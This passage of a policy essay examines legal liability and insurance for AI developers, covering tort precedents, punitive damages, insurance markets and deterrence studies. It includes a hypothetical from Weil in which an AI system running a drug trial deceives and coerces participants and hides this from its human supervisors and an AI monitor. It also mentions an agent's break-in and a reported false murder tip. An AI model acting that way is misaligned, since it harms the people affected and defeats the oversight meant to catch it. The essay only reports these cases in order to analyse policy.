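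A developer accused of leaving out a safeguard could rely on these cases, since ammonium nitrate, like an AI model, has many lawful uses. But the Oklahoma City ruling rested partly on the court's view that few people could find the ingredients for such a bomb, mix them properly and set them off. A model that guides a novice through a difficult attack removes that difficulty. AI developers also publish reports on how criminals use their models, so they would struggle to call such crimes unforeseeable.

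EU law places some duties on sellers before any harm occurs. Under a regulation that Williams and colleagues describe, suppliers of certain chemicals that can be used in explosives must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious transactions. EU food law requires each business to know who it bought an ingredient from and who it supplied, so that officials can trace a contaminated batch in both directions.

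Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly vet people who want to make major changes to a model, and that those people could keep records of the original model and their changes. The developer in the retail-chain case could ask for proof that a subscriber tests networks for a living. Such checks are much less useful for downloaded models. A tonne of fertiliser has to be delivered somewhere, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another for almost nothing.

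### Drugs and modified aircraft

In the largest example of suppliers paying for misuse of their products, opioid makers, distributors and pharmacies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion to settle claims that they fuelled addiction. In many of the suits, plaintiffs called the companies a public nuisance, as Florida now calls ChatGPT. The settlements show how much pressure states can apply, but they are weak legal precedent. Oklahoma's highest court rejected the nuisance theory in 2021, and the distributors already had a specific federal duty to report suspicious orders, whereas AI developers generally have no such duty.

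A drug's original maker can also be sued in California over harm from another company's copy. In *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), a pregnant woman had taken a generic version of a drug that Novartis once sold, and her twins were born with brain damage. The state's highest court let the family sue Novartis over the warning label, although Novartis hadn't made the pills and had sold its rights to the drug years earlier. Generic makers had to copy the original label, so a mistake in it would reach their customers too.

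This is a useful precedent for someone harmed by a modified open model, because the original developer's mistake can also remain in copies it never sees. But most American courts have refused to follow California. A company that adapts an open model can also fix the flaws it finds, whereas the generic manufacturer could not change the label.

Drug and aircraft regulators have rules for copies and modified versions that apply before anyone is hurt. Williams and colleagues explain that a generic manufacturer must show that its drug is equivalent to the original. The EU and UK let a company make minor changes to an approved drug after notifying the regulator, but require approval for major ones. Anyone who wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft must show how they affect the whole plane, and an extensive redesign may need a new certificate.

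Under similar rules, a company that made a major change to a model could have to show that its version still met the original's safety benchmarks. The aircraft rule seems the better guide, because fine-tuning for one purpose can weaken a safeguard elsewhere. Equivalence is easier to establish for a drug, which has a known active ingredient and dose. A model might pass every test the original passed and still behave differently when a user asks something the testers had not thought of. These rules also govern approval, and don't by themselves determine who should compensate the retail chain.

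### What each side leaves out

Ball lists COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone towers and internet services as innovations that benefited from liability waivers. The launch example is misleading on its own. Companies taking part in a launch waive claims against each other, but the launch company must normally insure against claims from the public, up to $500 million. The federal government may cover some claims above that amount. A person whose house a rocket destroyed would still have someone to claim from, unlike the retail chain under the immunity Ball proposes for certified developers. The waiver for COVID vaccines was much broader, but it came during a public health emergency.

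Supporters of strict liability cite nuclear power but don't always mention that the same law caps what operators owe and protects the reactor's designer. In most of the rulings against companies, the company had encouraged the wrongdoer or given them special treatment, as with Snapchat's filter and the morphine discounts. Victims usually lost when the company had only sold a useful product and a stranger used it to commit a crime. A developer that ignored a warning about one identifiable user falls between these two groups of cases.

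Supporters of limited liability tend not to mention that a company needs a federal agency's approval before it can run a reactor or sell a vaccine or an aircraft. Congress limited lawsuits in industries where another institution was already checking for danger, while SB 3444 would have limited them for AI based on documents the developer wrote itself. Guns and websites are the exceptions, since Congress protected both without requiring any agency to approve the product's safety. But unlike a gun manufacturer, which can't see the crime, a developer that hosts its model can often see the user's request. Its model also writes the answer, whereas a website's users write the posts.

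| Technology | Maker's control after sale | Liability rule | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guns | None over the shooter | No suits over criminal misuse, with six exceptions | Keep lawful guns available |
| Video recorders | None | Not liable for copying if the product has substantial lawful uses | Protect useful technology |
| Internet access | Can close accounts but sees little | Liable for users' copyright infringement only if intended | Knowledge is not intent |
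| Websites | Can remove posts and accounts | Not treated as publisher of other people's words | Let websites moderate |
| Nuclear power | Operator runs the plant | Operators' pool pays, up to about $16 billion | Companies would not build without a limit |
| Vaccines | Can recall unused doses | Claims go first to a no-fault fund | Manufacturers were leaving |
| Small aircraft | Can issue repair notices | Most claims end after 18 years, but not those of people on the ground | Production had collapsed |
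| Fertiliser | None | Courts rejected claims over two bombings | The crimes were unforeseeable |
| Hosted AI model | Can log, refuse and close accounts | Ordinary tort law, mostly untested | None yet |
| Open-weight AI model | None over downloaded copies | Ordinary tort law, mostly untested | None yet |

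## Whether liability would make developers safer

AI models face few official checks of the kind that reactors, vaccines and aircraft must pass, so supporters of developer liability expect the threat of damages to provide much of the public's protection. That threat deters developers least when the potential harm is largest, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

### Harm larger than the developer can pay for

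Suppose a developer's model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so a safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million a year would be worth its cost. But if the developer could pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss would be $20 million a year. It would save $30 million a year by leaving the safeguard out.

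A developer would gain nothing from reducing the harm of a catastrophe from $100 billion to $40 billion if paying for either would bankrupt it.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. He imagines a developer with $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety programmes, and the table shows what each would cost it under strict liability.

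| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected damages | Developer's total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

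The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one. If courts applied a negligence standard and accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would choose that instead, because $50 million with no damages is cheaper than $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. On Ramakrishnan's figures, a negligence standard would therefore encourage only the advanced programme, though he thinks it would encourage both of the stronger ones.

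Ramakrishnan also warns that a developer may become more reckless after causing a catastrophe. A developer awaiting a ruinous judgment has little to lose by rushing out a riskier model that might earn enough to save it.

All this assumes that managers make such calculations. Dean Ball thinks they tend not to think about extreme losses. In Hyperdimensional, he refers to empirical evidence that liability only weakly discourages such risks, but he names no study.

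### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. In the first example, the developer ignores $80 million of the $100 million in expected yearly harm. If smaller accidents with the same cause happen once every ten years, an extra $800 million in punitive damages each time would make the developer pay for the ignored $80 million a year. The $50 million safeguard would then save the developer money, provided it also prevented the smaller accidents.

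Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and an AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

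The same reasoning can apply to misuse. If a jury found that the agent that broke into the retail chain could as easily have shut down a power grid, it might add $800 million in punitive damages to the chain's $50 million. The extra money would be a windfall for the chain, but it could instead go to a safety fund, which Weil has proposed financing with punitive damages.

American law restricts punitive damages in two ways. Courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, which Weil concedes that victims could seldom prove in AI cases. He argues that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement. The U.S. Constitution also limits the size of awards, and states cannot remove that limit. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. The award in Weil's example is 200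 times the compensatory damages, and the one in the retail-chain case is 16 times.

Some precedent supports Weil. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages 526 times as large as the plaintiff's actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), however, the court explained that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and that juries may not punish a company for injuring people outside the case. Nearly all the victims of Weil's hypothetical catastrophes would be outside the case. A legislature might avoid the problem by replacing the punitive damages with a fine paid to the state.

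The practical difficulty is estimating the risk of something that didn't happen. If the jury in the clinical trial case had settled on 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would have fallen from $2 billion to $200 million. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Weil replies that juries already put figures on pain and suffering, and that their mistakes would do little damage unless they consistently erred in one direction. He adds elsewhere that regulators need similar estimates, and must make them before any accident has shown how the system fails. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but hindsight may well make jurors consistently overestimate the danger.

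A developer could also prevent only the accidents that lead to punitive damages. In the first example, suppose a $5 million filter stopped the smaller accidents but did nothing to prevent the catastrophe. The developer would buy it, avoid $80 million a year in expected punitive damages and leave the public in nearly as much danger as before. Weil acknowledges this problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would make the award depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk.

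Some catastrophes may come without warning, and Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, accepts that liability deals badly with these. For example, a terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen might succeed at the first attempt.

### How an insurer could demand more care

An insurer charges for a risk before anything goes wrong. Suppose one agreed to cover the full $100 billion and charged only its expected payout. The developer would pay $100 million a year without the safeguard and almost nothing with it, so it would spend the $50 million. This works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard exists. Otherwise it will charge the same either way, and the developer will save $50 million by going without the safeguard.

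In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist point to Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia, where fire insurance rewarded safer building. All three have a stake in the argument, since two of them founded an AI insurance company and the third consults for it. But the history of car insurance gives their argument some support. Allen (2026) notes in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that American car insurers paid for an institute, founded in 1959, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades.

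Insurance depends on liability to make developers safer, because a developer has little reason to insure against claims that no plaintiff can win. The Institute for Law & AI argues in its comment on California's draft AI policy, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), that insurance alone is unlikely to make companies bear the costs of their risks.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt that insurance would improve safety even if developers were liable. They base this on cyber insurance, which grew after a 2002 California law made companies tell people when hackers had stolen their data, and lawsuits followed. By 2012 federal officials hoped insurers would push companies to improve their security, but most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. They relied on questionnaires, which might record that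 a company used multi-factor authentication but not that it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more hopeful, and credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. The two accounts are compatible, because an insurer can require a simple, well-understood precaution without being able to judge a company's security as a whole. Neither shows how secure companies would have been without insurance. AI developers have few precautions as simple as multi-factor authentication, and a model's safeguards are harder to inspect than a company's network.

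### What insurers are doing about AI

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI claims from their coverage. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that W.R. Berkley wanted to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG and Great American also asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers sought exclusions too, and state regulators approved more than 80% of those requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

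By July 2026 insurers were increasingly applying to use three standard AI exclusions, a lawyer told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Allen counts more than 60 insurers that filed for exclusions in 2026. But in September most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, which left room for disputes over claims, according to Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026). By November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most customers hadn't checked theirs, according to Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026).

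Allen explains why AI is hard to insure. Insurers normally rely on their customers' losses being mostly independent, but one flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers also have no typical loss on which to base a premium. Air Canada's chatbot cost it 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. And customers know far more than insurers do about how they use AI.

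A small market for AI cover exists. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool after evaluating the tool itself, and Beazley's underwriters ask how a customer governs its AI before offering cover. This is closer to what supporters of insurance want. But Allen puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer, so one such policy would at best barely cover the retail chain's loss.

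The largest developers can't buy nearly enough insurance for a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, enough for six losses like the retail chain's but only 0.3% of a $100 billion catastrophe. Insurance policies that exclude AI could hurt victims more when the defendant is a small deployer. If the company that sold the hacker a network-testing tool had such a policy, the chain could collect only from the company's own assets.

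Strict liability also makes the public pay twice to insure against some injuries. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld points out that many victims already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. If developers must insure against the same injuries, the public pays for that coverage too, through higher prices. Geistfeld argues that strict liability could therefore leave people worse off even if it made products somewhat safer. His objection is to the cost of compensating people through lawsuits, and it doesn't show that developers would take less care.

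### Compulsory insurance

Weil wants the law to require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money for the developer to insure itself. He expects insurers to be more cautious than developers, and premiums would make developers pay for a risk as soon as they created it. He would reserve punitive damages for harm too large to insure. In the AXRP interview, he said the largest existing insurance policies of any kind were about $10 billion, and suggested letting developers prove that they could obtain more coverage.

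Insurers currently offer only small AI policies, so requiring even $10 billion in coverage would stop most developers from releasing powerful models, though the richest might insure themselves. Weil would accept some delay if it gave developers time to make their systems safer. But insurers would decide whether to delay a release, and Allen says they can't yet assess the risk.

Allen instead proposes that the federal government share catastrophic losses, as it does for terrorism, and certify companies that manage AI risks well. Sharing losses might bring insurers back. But if the government covered the worst losses without charging for that coverage, premiums would no longer reflect the danger of a catastrophe, and developers would have less reason to prevent one.

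### Reasons not to look for danger

Ramakrishnan warns that under both negligence and strict liability, a company has some reason not to run tests that could become evidence against it. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can order them to test and report. AI developers face much less regulation of this kind. They also employ many of the people who understand the technology best, so outsiders may not discover what a developer chooses not to investigate.

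He argues that liability can even encourage a more dangerous kind of release. Victims find it harder to trace harm to a downloaded model than to a hosted one, so a developer that wants to avoid lawsuits has a reason to publish the weights. Unlike strict liability, negligence also gives the developer a reason not to publish them, because a court might find the publication itself careless.

Some dangers become known only because a company looks for them. Anthropic seems to have discovered its agent's visa applications and false murder tip while searching old logs, and it told the governments concerned months after the events, according to Kahn. If every such discovery could lead to a lawsuit, a less scrupulous company might stop searching.

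Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *Catastrophic Liability*, that documenting safety work reduces a responsible developer's legal exposure. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company governs risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. But while records help a company that fixes the dangers it finds, they hurt one that releases the product without fixing them. A developer doesn't know before running a test how expensive any problem it finds will be to fix, so a cautious lawyer might still advise against testing.

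### Getting developers to investigate and report

One remedy is to protect reports of mistakes. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a NASA programme, and aviation officials generally won't use the reports to punish them unless the mistake was deliberate, criminal or led to an accident. Under a 2005 federal law, hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to patient safety organisations in confidence. Patients generally can't use those analyses in court, but they can still use their medical records.

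A similar law for AI could protect a developer's report on a break-in while leaving the original evidence available to victims. The retail chain could still demand the subscriber's conversations and the warnings that staff sent before the attack. It would lose access to the engineers' later account of what went wrong, which might have been its most useful document. That loss may be justified if other developers could use the report to prevent further attacks.

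Legislatures could also penalize developers for failing to look for harmful incidents. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that wrongfully injures someone should owe extra damages if it neither discovered and reported the incident nor took reasonable steps to do so. A developer that hadn't hired independent investigators could also owe extra damages, and its directors could be personally liable after a catastrophe.

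These penalties apply only if a victim wins, and concealment makes that less likely. If concealment cut the retail chain's chance of winning from 50% to 5%, the developer's expected damages would fall from $25 million to $2.5 million. A court would then have to multiply the damages by ten to remove the financial gain from concealment. Ramakrishnan himself doubts that changes to liability alone can solve the problem.

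Compulsory testing is a more direct way to make developers produce evidence about their models' safety. The tests would have to be hard to manipulate, and an independent reviewer would need the power to check them. Otherwise a developer could choose easy tests and use the results as evidence that it had been careful.

### Evidence from medicine, driving and consumer products

Courts have decided too few AI cases for anyone to measure how developers respond to them. Researchers have studied how doctors respond to liability much more closely. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020), Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of whether greater legal risk leads to better care. Of the 20 that examined deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no evidence of a link and 5 found limited evidence.

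Most such studies compare places or periods in which doctors faced somewhat more or less legal risk. *Defensive Medicine* (2019), by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, compares patients who could sue with patients who could not. American soldiers on active duty could not sue over careless treatment in military hospitals, but their families could, and everyone could sue civilian hospitals. The paper also uses the closure of some military hospitals, which moved patients to civilian ones. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The threat of lawsuits apparently led doctors to provide more care without making patients healthier.

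Other researchers have found that lawsuits do improve safety. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), studied five states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. Preventable injuries in those states' hospitals generally became more common than in states that did not adopt caps.

Driving provides clearer evidence of deterrence. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, 2004) compares American states from 1970 to 1998, when many adopted no-fault laws. Under these laws, drivers claim from their own insurers and have less right to sue each other. The paper estimates that this reduction in liability increased traffic deaths by about 6%. It also finds that deaths rose as more drivers had insurance, which suggests that compulsory insurance could make people less careful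 if its price doesn't depend on how careful they are.

Research on products is less encouraging for supporters of liability. Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd's *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007) compared accidental deaths, excluding road accidents, in states before and after they limited lawsuits. Most of the limits were associated with fewer deaths, and Rubin and Shepherd estimate that together they saved about 24,000 lives between 1981 and 2000. They suggest that lower legal costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper. But states that limited lawsuits may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the military study. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), found only a few studies of particular products, none of which showed that liability had made the product safer. They doubt that liability is worth its cost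 for widely sold products, whose makers already face regulators and customers who avoid dangerous goods.

Some of these findings may underestimate liability's effect on AI developers. A doctor's insurer usually pays the whole claim, and premiums depend more on specialty and location than on the doctor's own record. A leading AI developer would have to pay much of a large judgment itself. Doctors also need a licence, whereas other checks on AI are weak, so the threat of a lawsuit could do more to improve AI safety. A product's buyers may punish its maker for injuring them, but an AI developer's customers have less reason to care about harm to strangers, such as the retail chain.

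Other differences could make liability less effective for developers than for drivers. An injured driver usually knows who hit him, while a victim of fraud may not know that the criminal used a model. The studies also measure common injuries, so they are better evidence of how developers would respond to lawsuits over fraud or small break-ins than of how they would treat a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The military study suggests that liability would also lead to some wasted precautions, which for a developer might mean refusing harmless requests.

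Lawsuits can also deter developers through publicity. Ramakrishnan quotes the law professor Brian Fitzpatrick, who reports that several studies found that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it might lose in court. Ramakrishnan also cites evidence that plaintiffs' lawyers have helped start car recalls by investigating defects. A lawsuit over a small accident might therefore lead a developer to fix a danger even if the damages were modest.

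### Why both sides want rules before release

In a 2024 Wall Street Journal article, *Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI*, Ramakrishnan suggested that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought they were urgent. He now wants the law to require leading developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give independent parties the power to check that they do.

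Weil still wants liability to be the main policy, because companies know more than officials about how to make their models safer. He wants a developer that sees a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction to wait for better safety tools, even when no rule requires it. But he accepts that lawsuits leave gaps. For example, one developer's open release may help competitors catch up and push everyone to take less care, and no court would hold that developer liable for this. A private company may also be unable to stop a foreign government from stealing its model weights. He would accept some direct regulation in such cases, as long as the statute preserved the right to sue.

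Ball, who wants to limit lawsuits, has suggested technical standards specifically for catastrophic risks. He and Weil disagree about whether a developer that meets those standards should still have to pay when someone is hurt.

A regulator could order the developer in the first example to buy the $50 million safeguard, however little money the developer would have left after a catastrophe. But the regulator would first have to know that the safeguard existed and worked. Schwarcz and Wolff also expect regulators to make mistakes. They would start by requiring companies to report AI harms and to test and audit their systems, which would help officials learn what to require next. In cybersecurity, the federal government waited for insurers to gather this kind of information. Congress did not pass a broad law on reporting attacks against critical infrastructure until 2022, twenty years after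 California passed its law on data breaches.
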